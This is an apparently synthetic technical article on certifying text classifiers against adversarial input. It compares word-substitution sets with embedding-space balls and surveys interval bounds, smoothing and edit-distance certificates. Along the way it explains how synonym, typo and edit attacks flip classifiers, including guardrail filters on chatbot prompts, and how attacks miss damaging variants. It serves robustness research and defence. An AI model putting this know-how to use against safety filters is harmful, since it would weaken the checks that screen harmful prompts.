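# Word-substitution sets and embedding-space balls as threat models for certifying text classifiers

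## Word vectors, certificates and the region a certificate covers

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or harmful or harmless for a message to a chatbot. Most text classifiers today are neural networks, and a change that no reader would care about, such as swapping one word for a synonym, sometimes changes their answer. A robustness certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same answer for every input in a stated region around the original text.

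How useful a certificate is depends on the region it covers. Researchers first developed certificates for images, where the usual region is a ball, meaning every picture whose pixels differ from the original's by at most a small amount. Text has no such obvious choice, and the term "certified robustness" is used for certificates over two kinds of region. Some cover a finite set of texts made by swapping words for others on a list. Others cover a ball around the vectors that represent the words inside the network, and almost no point in that ball corresponds to a word.

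### From words to a score

Neural networks compute with real numbers, so words must first be converted to numbers. An embedding is a function that maps each word, token or sentence to a vector of real numbers, where a token is the unit a model reads, often a fragment of a word. The vector itself is also called an embedding. For single words, the function is a table with one row per vocabulary entry. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) uses a table with 300 numbers per word. These numbers are learned from large amounts of text, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors. Similar context is only a rough guide to similar meaning, since "good" and "bad" appear in much the same sentences.

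The simplest classifier that Jia and colleagues built looks up the vector of every word in a film review, averages the vectors, and passes the average through a small two-layer network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, sums them and adds a constant. An activation function is applied between the layers. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The network outputs a single number, the score, and the review counts as positive if the score is above zero and negative if it is below. A classifier with more than two labels computes one score per label and picks the highest.

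Larger classifiers, even one built on an eight-billion-parameter model, also make their final decision from a weighted sum over a vector. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) studies guardrail classifiers, the filters that stop harmful prompts from reaching a language model. In the versions studied, a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, condenses the whole prompt into one vector x. The last step computes σ(w·x + b), where w and b are fixed weights and the sigmoid function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Because σ always rises with its input, the output exceeds a threshold exactly when the linear score w·x + b exceeds a corresponding threshold.

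The embedding function gives every sentence a vector, but most vectors don't correspond to any sentence, and nobody can invert the function to find which texts a region of vectors contains. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) discusses this mismatch between regions of vectors and the texts they are supposed to represent as the embedding gap. It therefore matters for a certificate at which step between text and vector the region is defined.

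### What a certificate proves

A threat model specifies which inputs an attacker may submit in place of the original. When the inputs are vectors, it usually limits the size of the change, as measured by a norm, a rule that gives every vector a length. For the change (3, −4), the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, 5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the coordinates, 4, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of their absolute values, 7. In the plane, the points within a fixed distance of a centre fill a circle under ℓ2, a square under ℓ∞ and a diamond under ℓ1.

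Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, turn certification into a minimisation problem. Search the whole region for the input at which the score of the correct label exceeds that of some other label by the smallest margin. If the margin is still positive there, it is positive everywhere in the region, and the classifier is certifiably robust at that input. With a single score, as in the film-review example, it is enough that the lowest score in the region stays above zero. (A classifier can also be constant and wrong, which is why papers usually report certified accuracy: the share of test inputs with an answer that is both correct and certified.)

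This definition does not refer to any attack. *CluCERT* (2025), a method for certifying language models, also defines certified robustness as independent of specific attack strategies. Testing shows only that a classifier survives the existing attacks that the tester runs. Kezins and colleagues write that red-teaming, in which people or programs try to break a system, establishes "the absence of attacks tried, not the absence of attacks possible".

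A classifier's accuracy under attack can be much higher than its accuracy when every allowed substitution is checked. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) trained a sentiment classifier that reads film reviews letter by letter, and included successful attacks in the training to make it more robust. Their threat model allowed up to three keyboard typos per sentence. Under HotFlip, a standard attack that searches for the most damaging letter changes, the classifier still got 74.9% of test sentences right. When they tried every allowed combination of typos, accuracy fell to 25.8%, so HotFlip had missed a damaging variant for about half of all test sentences. One of the misses they print for their models is "you've seen them a million times", whose classification changes from negative to positive when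 "seen" becomes "sern".

When the same group allowed synonym swaps instead of typos, the two figures were 76.8% and 74.6%, a gap of only 2.2 points. Each sentence had far fewer variants, so the attack was less likely to miss one that fooled the classifier. An attack score is therefore a fair estimate of true robustness when the region is small, but it can be badly wrong when the region is large. A third classifier, trained to make its robustness easy to prove, scored 73.1% on the typo task by either measure. The tradeoff was lower accuracy on unaltered sentences, 74.2% compared with 79.0% for the hardened classifier.

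### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a region and tries to construct the proof. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), it returns one of three answers: the property holds, the property is violated, or unknown. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "holds". *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines a verifier as complete if it can prove every true statement. An incomplete verifier sometimes fails to find a proof for a region where the classifier's answer is constant.

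Nobody can do without soundness, since an unsound proof is no proof. Completeness is a matter of budget. Li and colleagues point out that complete verification is NP-complete, so every known method can need a running time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Approximation does not rescue the situation either. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee to certify even a constant fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would certify. (A further family of methods adds random noise to the input and settles for a guarantee that may fail with a small, stated probability.)

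Incomplete verifiers are fast because they use a relaxation, a larger region that contains the one of interest and is easier to handle. As Jia and colleagues explain, if the classifier's answer is constant over the larger region, it is also constant over the smaller one. If the proof fails, the classifier may still be robust over the smaller region, because the answer may change only at points outside it. A failed proof therefore does not show that an attack exists.

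Software that implements a sound verification algorithm can still have bugs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eight of the thirteen tools in that year's round of the field's annual contest gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The number of these failures per tool ranged from 1 for the winner to 955 for an early prototype. Many verification algorithms also assume exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds at every step, so a score very close to zero can change sign.

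### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a fast incomplete method, and much of the work on text relies on it. It carries a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the network, one layer at a time. To add two intervals, add their lower limits and add their upper limits. A negative weight swaps the two limits. A function that never decreases, such as ReLU, applies to each limit separately. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, works through a tiny network with one input x₁ between 0 and 1 and another, x₂, between 2 and 3:

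2x₁ + x₂ lies in [2·0 + 2, 2·1 + 3] = [2, 5]
ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) lies in [ReLU(2), ReLU(5)] = [2, 5]

The whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice, but the bounds are loose because the method doesn't track how one unit depends on another. For example, if x ranges over [0, 1], then x + (−x) is always 0, but IBP returns [−1, 1]. In a deep network, this looseness accumulates until the final interval is useless. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, addressed this for images by training the network against its own IBP bounds, which made those bounds tight.

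### Why balls suited images

For an image, an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lets each pixel value move by up to ε independently of the others. This is a list of intervals, so IBP can start from it without any relaxation. The ball also has a plausible meaning, because if no pixel changes by more than a barely visible amount, the picture still shows the same thing and should keep its label.

The usual explanation of why this does not transfer to text, that images are continuous and language is discrete, is not quite right, because pixels are discrete too. Casadio and colleagues give this explanation, describing images as vectors in a continuous space where every point is a valid image. But an ordinary image file stores each colour channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. After rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, only the multiples of 1/255 are real pixel values. The values between them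 match no real pixel, just as a vector between two words matches no word.

Images differ from text in how closely the real inputs are spaced. A common radius in image work is 8/255, which lets a colour channel keep its value or move up to eight steps either way, giving up to 17 storable values (fewer near black or white). A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel images, has 3,072 channel values, so the ball around it contains up to 17 to the power 3,072 storable pictures, a number with about 3,780 digits. A proof over the ball also covers points that no file can store, but any such point in the valid range rounds to a storable picture that is also in the ball, at most half a step away in each channel.

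Certifying so many pictures at once is hard. Ladner and colleagues list a network, trained for certification at radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, that classifies 57.19% of test images correctly and has a certificate for 35.49%. Its counterpart for the smaller radius of 2/255 classifies 83.54% correctly and has a certificate for 66.04%. These figures are low, but the certificates cover pictures that somebody could submit.

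A vocabulary might have fifty thousand word vectors scattered through a 300-dimensional space, with no underlying grid and no guarantee that any vector has another nearby. A small ball around one word's vector may therefore contain no other word, and rounding a point in such a ball to the nearest word gives back the word at the centre. The verifier's proof then covers infinitely many vectors but only one text, which the classifier had already read. Kezins and colleagues go further and hold that standard balls carry no semantic meaning for text. That claim is too strong for larger balls, which can contain other words, but someone then has to check which words those are.

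### A vocabulary of four words

We can do all of this by hand in a toy example. Suppose a language has four words, each with a vector of two numbers, and every text is one word long. The classifier computes the score s(v) = v₁ − v₂ + 1, where v₁ and v₂ are the coordinates of the word's vector, and labels the text "positive" when s is above 0.

| Word | Vector | Score s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
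| good | (0, 0) | 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 | positive |
| fine | (1, 1) | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 | positive |
| great | (−1, −1) | −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 | positive |
| bad | (−0.8, 0.8) | −0.8 − 0.8 + 1 = −0.6 | negative |

All four answers are correct. Suppose that the original text is "good", and that an attacker wants the classifier to call it negative.

One threat model lets the attacker choose from a list of synonyms. If the list is "good", "fine" and "great", the region consists of three points. *S-GBT* (2026), a recent example, certifies against every combination of synonyms in a sentence. The other threat model draws a ball of radius ε around (0, 0) and lets the attacker submit any vector inside it, whether or not that vector corresponds to a word. Of the nine earlier methods with non-probabilistic guarantees that Casadio and colleagues tabulate, five certify against changes to words or characters and four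 against balls. The question is when a proof over one region also holds for the other, and what is lost by using one region in place of the other when it does not.

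## Sets of allowed word swaps

In the four-word language every text was one word long, so a single list of synonyms described everything the attacker could submit. A longer text needs one list per position. Let a text x consist of the words x₁ to x_L, and let S(x, i) be the words that an attacker may put at position i, always including the original word. Jia and colleagues define the substitution set as every text that takes one word from each list:

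B(x) = { x̃ : x̃ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) for every i from 1 to L }

The size of this set is the product of the list lengths. For "a good film", suppose the lists are {a}, {good, fine, great} and {film, movie}. The set then has 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 members, including "a great movie".

A stricter version adds a swap budget δ, the largest number of words the attacker may replace at once. With δ = 1, "a great movie" and "a fine movie" are no longer allowed, which leaves four texts. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses this version but sets the budget to the full length of the text in its experiments, which is the hardest case.

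A budget greatly reduces the number of variants. A 100-word text with eight alternatives for every word has 9¹⁰⁰ variants, or about 10⁹⁵. A budget of three swaps reduces this to about 83 million, which a computer can run through a small network one by one. Jia and colleagues set no budget, and their substitution sets for IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, have a median size of 10³¹ and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. The median is roughly the number of variants produced by 32 or 33 words with eight alternatives each.

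A certificate over B(x) covers every combination of listed swaps and nothing else. The attacker may still rephrase the sentence, move a clause, misspell a word or use a synonym that the list lacks. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, point out that inserting a single word is enough to void any certificate that covers only substitutions. (This is a different Huang from the one behind the 2019 typo experiments.)

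Gaps in the lists can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. Jia and colleagues have no substitutes for words outside a vocabulary of 50,000. They saw that training for certified accuracy would push a classifier to rely on those words, which the attacker can't change, so they deleted them from the reviews. But 24,389 words inside the vocabulary have no listed neighbours either, and these were not deleted, so some of the incentive remains.

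### Where the lists come from

Jia and colleagues adapted their lists from an attack that Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018. For each word, they took up to eight nearest neighbours within a distance limit in a "counter-fitted" vector space, where other researchers had adjusted the word vectors to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. At test time, they also ran a language model over the six words on each side and removed any swap that made the passage much less probable.

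The original attack recomputed the lists after every swap, so a word could change several times and drift from its initial meaning, and one swap could affect which others were allowed. Jia and colleagues computed all lists from the unaltered text and allowed one replacement per position. The region is a product of lists only because of this change.

Giving each word and its neighbours the same vector would be an easier way to guarantee robustness to swaps, but it would leave a sentiment classifier with little useful vocabulary. Neighbours have neighbours of their own, so merging each pair merges whole chains of words. Jia and colleagues found that one merged class would contain 19,122 of the 50,000 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Words must therefore keep separate vectors, and each text needs its own proof of robustness.

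Later papers use a similar method with small changes. *S-GBT* and *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) both define a word's synonyms as its k nearest words within a given Euclidean distance. Ye and colleagues include every word whose cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, is at least 0.8. So the finite set of texts usually comes from a neighbourhood in a vector space, restricted to the points that are words. The classifier typically uses a different table of word vectors.

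### Certifying a majority vote

For sets too large to check one by one, Jia and colleagues enclose the vectors of the listed words in a box and run interval bound propagation on the box. Ye and colleagues handle large sets without enclosing the vectors in a region. They use a form of randomised smoothing, which replaces the classifier's single answer with a majority vote over its answers to randomly altered inputs.

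The method needs two lists for each word. The attacker's list contains the word's synonyms. The defender's noise list, usually longer, contains the words that can randomly replace it. To classify a text, the defender replaces every word with a random draw from that word's noise list and runs the original classifier on the result. The defender repeats this many times and returns the most frequent label. g(X, c) is the probability that a random rewrite of the text X gets label c.

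Now suppose that the attacker replaces one word with a synonym. The defender then draws from the synonym's noise list instead of the original word's. If the two lists have the same length and share 95% of their words, the draws can be paired up so that they agree 95% of the time, and whenever they agree the attacker's swap has had no effect. For each word, let q be the smallest such overlap over all its synonyms. With a budget of δ swaps, the attacker's best targets are the δ words with the smallest overlaps, and no swap can move any label's probability by more than

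1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_δ

The swaps can lower the winner's vote share by up to this bound and raise the runner-up's by the same amount, so the vote is certifiably robust if the winner leads by more than twice the bound. With three swaps and an overlap of 0.95 each, the product is 0.857, the bound is 0.143 and the required lead is 0.285. A vote of 70% to 30% is certified because its lead is 0.40.

With fifty such swaps the bound rises to 0.92, and no lead is large enough. Ye and colleagues can still let the attacker change every word, but only because most of their overlaps are exactly 1. They link words through chains of synonyms, and when a linked group has no more than K words, every word in it gets the whole group as its noise list, so a swap within the group doesn't affect the random draws. This is in effect the merging that Jia and colleagues rejected, with a cap on the size of the merged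 classes.

The cap matters a good deal. With one convolutional network (a type that scans the text in short windows) on IMDB, Ye and colleagues measured the following:

| Cap K | Accuracy on unaltered text | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

At K = 1,000, nearly every correct prediction is certified, but the noise has destroyed much of the information the classifier needs.

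Nobody can compute g exactly, because that would mean classifying every possible rewrite. The defender estimates it from a sample and runs a statistical test, for example at the 1% level. If the vote on some text fails the robustness condition, the test has at most a 1% chance of passing it. More samples reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. The certificate also applies only to the vote, so an operator who certifies the vote but deploys the original classifier to avoid the extra runs has no guarantee.

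The method of Ye and colleagues needs only the classifier's outputs, so they could apply it to BERT, a transformer too large for the interval methods of the time. They reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. An ordinary BERT classifier scored 91% on unaltered reviews and 20.1% under a standard synonym attack. The method's certified accuracy was much lower on a set of Amazon reviews, at 24.92%, but still higher than the 14.00% reached by the interval method of Jia and colleagues.

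### Masks in place of synonyms

A second kind of noise hides words, which removes the need for the attacker's list. *CluCERT*, from December 2025, applies it to large language models. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. CluCERT then keeps a random selection of them, masks the others, and fills the gaps with similar words from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and from other sources. It makes 1,000 variants, clusters them by meaning, discards all but the largest cluster, and takes a vote among ChatGPT-3.5's answers.

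The proof starts with the chance that the program keeps none of the words the attacker changed. If the text has n words, the program keeps s of them, and the attacker has changed d, this chance is C(n − d, s) / C(n, s), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from n. With 20 words, four kept and two changed, it is 3,060 / 4,845, or 63%. In those cases the masked versions of the original and attacked texts are identical, so the attacker can influence the answer only in the other 37%. If the answer could change in all of those remaining cases, the guarantee would require a lead of 74 points. *CluCERT* lowers this requirement with a factor γ, the chance that the answer changes when the program keeps a changed word.

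The average certified radius, counted in words, is 1.58 on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, and 3.51 on AG News, a news collection, at a nominal confidence of 95%. These figures are safer to treat as estimates than as proofs. They apply to the shortened text, and an attacker's change might alter which words survive the shortening. The method also approximates γ rather than bounding it, assuming that the model's answer is unrelated to whether the kept words include a changed one. An attacker would pick words for which that assumption is false. Finally, the proof assumes that the kept words fully determine the refilled text, but a synonym for a masked word depends on that word, which the attacker may have replaced.

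Certificates of this kind use no list of allowed swaps, so the attacker may replace a word with any other word. One swap turns "a good film" into "a bad film". A proof that the classifier's answer survives every one-word swap in that text would also prove that the classifier gets one of the two wrong. This matters less for long texts, where one or two words seldom decide the right answer.

### Certificates that count edits

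To cover insertions and deletions, researchers measure change by the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues smooth the classifier by deleting each word with a fixed probability p, classifying what is left, and taking a vote. If an attacker makes r edits, the random deletions remove every trace of them with probability at least pʳ, leaving the same fragments that the original text could have left. The attack can therefore change a label's probability by at most 1 − pʳ.

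For example, suppose p is 0.9, so that about nine words in ten disappear, and the classifier gives the right label to 95% of the fragments and one other label to the rest. Five edits can change each label's probability by at most 0.41, so the right label still leads by 54% to 46% in the worst case. Six edits could put the other label ahead, so the certified radius is 5.

In this scheme, the formula for the radius is the same whether the attacker may only replace words or may also insert and delete them. Replacement is already the worst case, since it removes one word and adds another. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) restates the two sets of bounds in identical form.

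The median radius in the *CERT-ED* experiments was 2 edits for AG News and IMDB, 6 for a spam collection and 8 for a set of satirical and genuine news articles that average 385 words. These radii hold with 95% confidence. For IMDB, a radius of 2 covers more than 10¹⁴ texts, because the edits can occur anywhere and introduce any word. The median substitution set from Jia and colleagues is far larger, with 10³¹ texts. Neither region contains the other, because the radius allows two arbitrary edits while the substitution set allows dozens of swaps from short lists.

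Longer texts can lose a larger share of their words before they become unreadable. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) therefore let the deletion rate depend on length, and the median number of texts in a certified region grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. They also note that an older smoothing method, which perturbs and reorders embedding vectors, typically yields certificates that cover no edits.

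Deletion smoothing still leaves a chance of error and needs thousands of runs per text. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid both with a Lipschitz constant, a number G such that one edit never changes the classifier's margin (the winning label's score minus another label's) by more than G. If the margin is 2.7 and G is 1, two edits cannot reduce the margin to zero. The certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down. With several labels, it is the smallest such value across all the other labels.

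G is hard to find. In an ordinary network one multiplies the constants of the layers, but here the layers after the first receive sequences of vectors, for which the Levenshtein distance is not defined. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use an extension of it. To compare two sequences, they match vectors in order, then add the lengths of the differences between matched vectors and the lengths of any unmatched vectors. The distance is the smallest total that any such matching gives. Their classifiers read text character by character, so inserting or deleting a character changes the sequence of vectors by at most the length of the longest character vector, and replacing one changes it by at most the largest distance between two character vectors. The larger of these two numbers is the constant of the embedding layer. Similar bounds for the later layers follow from their weights. Although the calculation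 uses vectors, the resulting certificate applies only to texts.

On AG News, the best of these classifiers correctly labeled 74.80% of unaltered texts. Exhaustive checking showed that it labeled 62.07% correctly under every possible one-character edit, and the Lipschitz bound proved this for 38.80%. The bound took about a hundredth of a second per text, while the exhaustive check took 29 seconds. For two edits, the bound proved 13.93% and an attack reduced accuracy to 46.47%, so the true robust accuracy is between those two figures.

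Constraining the Lipschitz constant greatly reduces accuracy. On SST-2, ordinary training produced a classifier with 87.2% accuracy and no certificates. Forcing the constant down to 1 gave 66.6% accuracy and certificates for 7.2% of examples, while always giving the same answer scores 55.7%. The networks were also very small, with a single convolutional layer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on such methods, describes the work as a first step for language. The same calculation cannot be applied to standard transformers because they have no finite Lipschitz constant.

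### When a swap changes the number of tokens

So far, each word has counted as one unit of input. Most current models read tokens instead, and a synonym may have more tokens than the word it replaces. Suppose a model reads "first-rate" as three tokens and "a", "good" and "film" as one each. Replacing "good" with "first-rate" in "a good film" lengthens the input from three tokens to five and moves "film" from third place to fifth.

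Splitting words into pieces doesn't change the substitution set, which is defined over words, but it does complicate the proof. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that interval bound propagation requires an input of fixed length. An interval for the third vector makes little sense if that vector represents "film" in one variant and a piece of "first-rate" in another. The 2019 typo experiments certified a classifier that reads letters, so Ye and colleagues go too far when they say that interval methods cannot handle character-level models either. However, typos that replace one letter with another keep the length fixed, which synonyms generally don't.

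Smoothing avoids this difficulty because it treats the model and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, as a single black box. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues define the attacker's edits on words separated by spaces, independently of the model's tokenizer. Swapping "good" for "first-rate" then counts as one edit. The same swap would be three edits in the model's tokens, one replacement and two insertions, so a radius of 2 would not cover it. Comparing certified radii therefore requires knowing the unit of each.

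A tokenizer may split a word quite differently after one letter changes, and this problem is open for Lipschitz bounds. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say their approach would need a bound on this effect, among other things.

### Is this the guarantee that matters?

Certifying substitution sets and ignoring balls is appealing for three reasons. Every member of the set is a text that someone could type, so any failure in the set could happen. Anyone can read the lists and see what the certificate covers. Whether the claim is true depends only on which labels the classifier gives to texts, not on how it represents words internally.

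If two networks give the same label to every text, they are robust on exactly the same substitution sets, even if their word vectors have nothing in common, whereas what an embedding-space ball contains depends on those vectors. Proving robustness on a substitution set can still depend on the network's internals. For example, a Lipschitz bound is computed from the weights, so it may certify one of these networks and not the other.

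Every member can be typed by construction, but that is a weak requirement. The user of a certificate wants texts that mean the same as the original, and many members don't. Among the successful attacks that Jia and colleagues print, "Jim Carrey shines in this beautiful movie" becomes "Jim Carrey stars in this handsome movie", which is tolerable. But in the same review, "I ca n't wait till this comes out" becomes "I could n't wait unless this comes out", and elsewhere the "worst" film becomes the "toughest".

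Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether such changes preserve meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Texts from the Alzantot attack, whose lists Jia and colleagues adapted, averaged 2.70. That is below the midpoint, a poor score for what is usually called synonym substitution. The adapted lists are probably somewhat better, since they rule out repeated swaps. The judges also saw only texts that had fooled a classifier, and these may be worse than the average text in the set.

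The lists themselves fare no better. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took words that an attack had replaced in AG News articles, looked up the 30 nearest neighbours of each in the counter-fitted space, and sorted them with the help of WordNet. On average, the 30 neighbours comprised:

| Kind of neighbour | Average number out of 30 |
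|---|---|
| Synonym in the sense used in the text | 0.22 |
| Synonym in some other sense of the word | 1.01 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 |
| Antonym | 0 |
| None of these | 27.22 |

This audit is harsher than a test of Jia and colleagues' lists would be, because they used eight neighbours rather than 30 and set a distance limit. WordNet is also a strict standard, since a word can be a good replacement without being a listed synonym, and Chiang and Lee did not have people check the last group. But even if every synonym were among the nearest eight, the average list of eight would contain 1.23 synonyms (15%), most of them in the wrong sense.

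A human-made dictionary doesn't solve the problem by itself. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 swaps by an attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet, and only 20.2% matched the sense of the word in the text. For example, WordNet's synonyms for "recommend" include "commend", which fits "I highly recommend it", and "urge", which belongs to another sense. A similarity threshold doesn't reliably separate the two kinds either. When Chiang and Lee used cosine similarity to tell right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms, it scored 0.627 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

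People can read and correct a bad list of swaps, and there is some evidence that this works. Morris and colleagues took TextFooler, another synonym attack, raised its similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker. On IMDB, the average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.41 to 4.06, and the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. Much of the classifier's apparent fragility had come from swaps that no careful reader would have allowed. The grammar checker still missed many errors, which Chiang and Lee could discover by looking at the texts. After they had put an average of 4.37 verbs into the wrong form, it flagged fewer than one error per sentence.

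One person could realistically read the lists. At most 25,611 words in Jia and colleagues' vocabulary have any neighbours, which makes about 205,000 pairs at eight each, or around 570 hours of reading at ten seconds per pair. The formal definition also allows the most important correction, which is to choose swaps according to the sense in which the text uses the word, because S(x, i) may depend on the whole text. Nobody can read the 10³¹ combinations, however, and fifteen swaps that are each acceptable may together produce nonsense, though a swap budget limits this.

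Removing a bad entry from the set of allowed swaps never voids a certificate, because the set only shrinks, but adding a missing synonym does, and the defender then has to prove the claim again. Attackers will also look for these missing synonyms. *S-GBT* makes the related objection that many certified defences assume access to the attacker's synonym list, which a defender seldom has.

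## Balls around word vectors

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's synonym list can drop lists altogether and certify the classifier against every vector near the original one. In the simplest case, the attacker may change a single word. Let x₁ to x_L be the vectors of a text with L words, and let i be the position of that word. The embedding ball of radius ε is

{ (x′₁, …, x′_L) : ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε, and x′ⱼ = xⱼ for every j ≠ i }

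where p is 1, 2 or ∞, depending on the norm.

If the score is a weighted sum w·x + b, its lowest value over the ball is the score at the centre minus ε‖w‖_q. The norm for the weights is not always the norm of the ball: q is ∞ for an ℓ1 ball, 2 for an ℓ2 ball and 1 for an ℓ∞ ball. In the four-word language the weights are (1, −1) and "good" scores 1, so the lowest scores are

ℓ1: 1 − ε
ℓ2: 1 − 1.414ε
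ℓ∞: 1 − 2ε

These reach zero at 1, 0.707 and 0.5, which are the certified radii of "good" under the three norms.

All three numbers are for the same classifier at the same word, so a radius means little unless the norm is stated. At equal radius, the ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball, which lies inside the ℓ∞ cube. The differences grow with the number of coordinates. With 300 coordinates per word, the corners of a cube of radius ε are 17.3ε from its centre in Euclidean distance.

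The vectors of two words usually differ a little in every coordinate. If they differ by 0.1 in each of 300 coordinates, the ℓ∞ distance between them is 0.1, the ℓ2 distance is 1.73 and the ℓ1 distance is 30. An ℓ1 ball of radius 1.8 allows a change of 1.8 in one coordinate, but only 0.006 in each if all 300 change equally. It therefore extends furthest in directions where there are few words.

### Several words at once

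When several words change, the ball can be defined in two ways. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives each changed word its own ball of radius ε. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) joins the changed words' vectors into one long vector and limits its total change to ε. With two changed words, the ℓ2 norm and ε = 0.2, separate balls let both vectors move by 0.2, giving a combined change of 0.283, which the second definition excludes. The two definitions are equivalent under the ℓ∞ norm.

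The defender has to choose which word vectors may move. Guaranteeing robustness to changes in any two words of a 16-word sentence takes 120 proofs, one for each pair. The defender can instead certify a single region in which every vector in the sequence may move by up to ε, but this region contains all the smaller regions of the same radius, so it is harder to certify.

### Following a ball through a transformer

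Transformer layers mix information between positions through attention. From each position's vector, a layer computes a query, a key and a value using fixed weights. To update position i, the layer takes the dot product of i's query with each position's key, which gives one attention score per position. Softmax turns these scores into positive attention weights that sum to 1. The result for position i is the weighted average of the values.

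Inside a ball both factors of such a product can vary, which does not happen in a simple feed-forward network. Shi and colleagues enclose each product between two linear functions. Suppose that x lies in [1, 2] and y in [1, 3]. Then (x − 1)(y − 1) and (x − 1)(3 − y) cannot be negative, and multiplying them out gives

x + y − 1 ≤ xy ≤ 3x + y − 3

Interval bound propagation would record only that xy lies in [1, 6]. The linear limits also capture how the product depends on x and y, so terms can cancel in later steps. The verifier uses linear limits for the exponentials and the division in the softmax too. Substituting these limits layer by layer produces a linear function of the input vectors that never exceeds the classifier's margin. The formula for weighted sums gives this function's lowest value over the ball. The verifier repeats this for different values of ε to find the largest one it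 can certify.

The table below gives the average ℓ2 radii for changes to one word on Yelp, a collection of restaurant and business reviews. The last column gives the average distance to the nearest real word that changes the label, which the researchers found by trying every word in the vocabulary.

| Layers | Radius by interval bounds | Radius by linear limits | Nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|
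| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The linear bounds are a large improvement, but they too lose most of their strength within three layers. With two changed words, the average certified radius fell from 0.290 for one layer to 0.035 for three. The distance to the nearest label-changing word hardly changes, so the radius probably shrinks more because of the verifier than because of the networks. These results come from ten short sentences per collection and from small networks that Shi and colleagues trained themselves, with a simplified normalisation step. They left out BERT because it was too hard to verify tightly at the time.

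The certified radius, as a share of the distance to the nearest label-changing word, also depends on the norm. For the one-layer network, it was 48% under ℓ2, 27% under ℓ∞ and 13% under ℓ1.

In 2021 Gregory Bonaert and colleagues introduced DeepT, a verifier based on zonotopes, and tested it on both synonym swaps and balls. A zonotope consists of a centre plus a list of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that can take any value from −1 to 1. Different units share the same coefficients, which preserves the dependencies between them. For example, a number x in [0, 1] becomes 0.5 + 0.5α and its negative −0.5 − 0.5α, so their sum is exactly 0, which interval bounds cannot show. An ordinary zonotope can represent an ℓ∞ cube exactly but not a round ℓ2 ball. DeepT can represent the ball by bounding some of the coefficients jointly, using the same norm as the ball.

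### Larger models, and balls around other vectors

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) certifies a true ball around the vector of one changed word, using the ℓ1 norm. It improves the limits on products. In the example above, xy also has the upper limit x + 2y − 2, and which of the two limits is closer depends on x and y. Any weighted average of the two is also valid, so the program tunes the proportions for all products together, much as one trains a network, until the proof succeeds.

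For networks with six layers, this gave radii up to 3.6 times as large as those from the method of Shi and colleagues. The factor was up to about 2.7 for TinyBERT, a compressed four-layer version of BERT, and a single-layer network gained little. Finding one radius also took longer, averaging 16 minutes instead of 11 seconds on the six-layer network for SST.

The same paper correctly says that a certificate can relieve concern about any synonym attack inside its ball, but acknowledges in the related-work section that such a ball "may contain few words that are practically meaningful".

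Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, let all token vectors vary at once, each within an ℓ∞ ball around the embedding step's output. In GPT-2, this step only adds a fixed vector for each position, so the ball is equivalent to one around the token's own vector. BERT models also normalise the sum, so the two balls differ somewhat.

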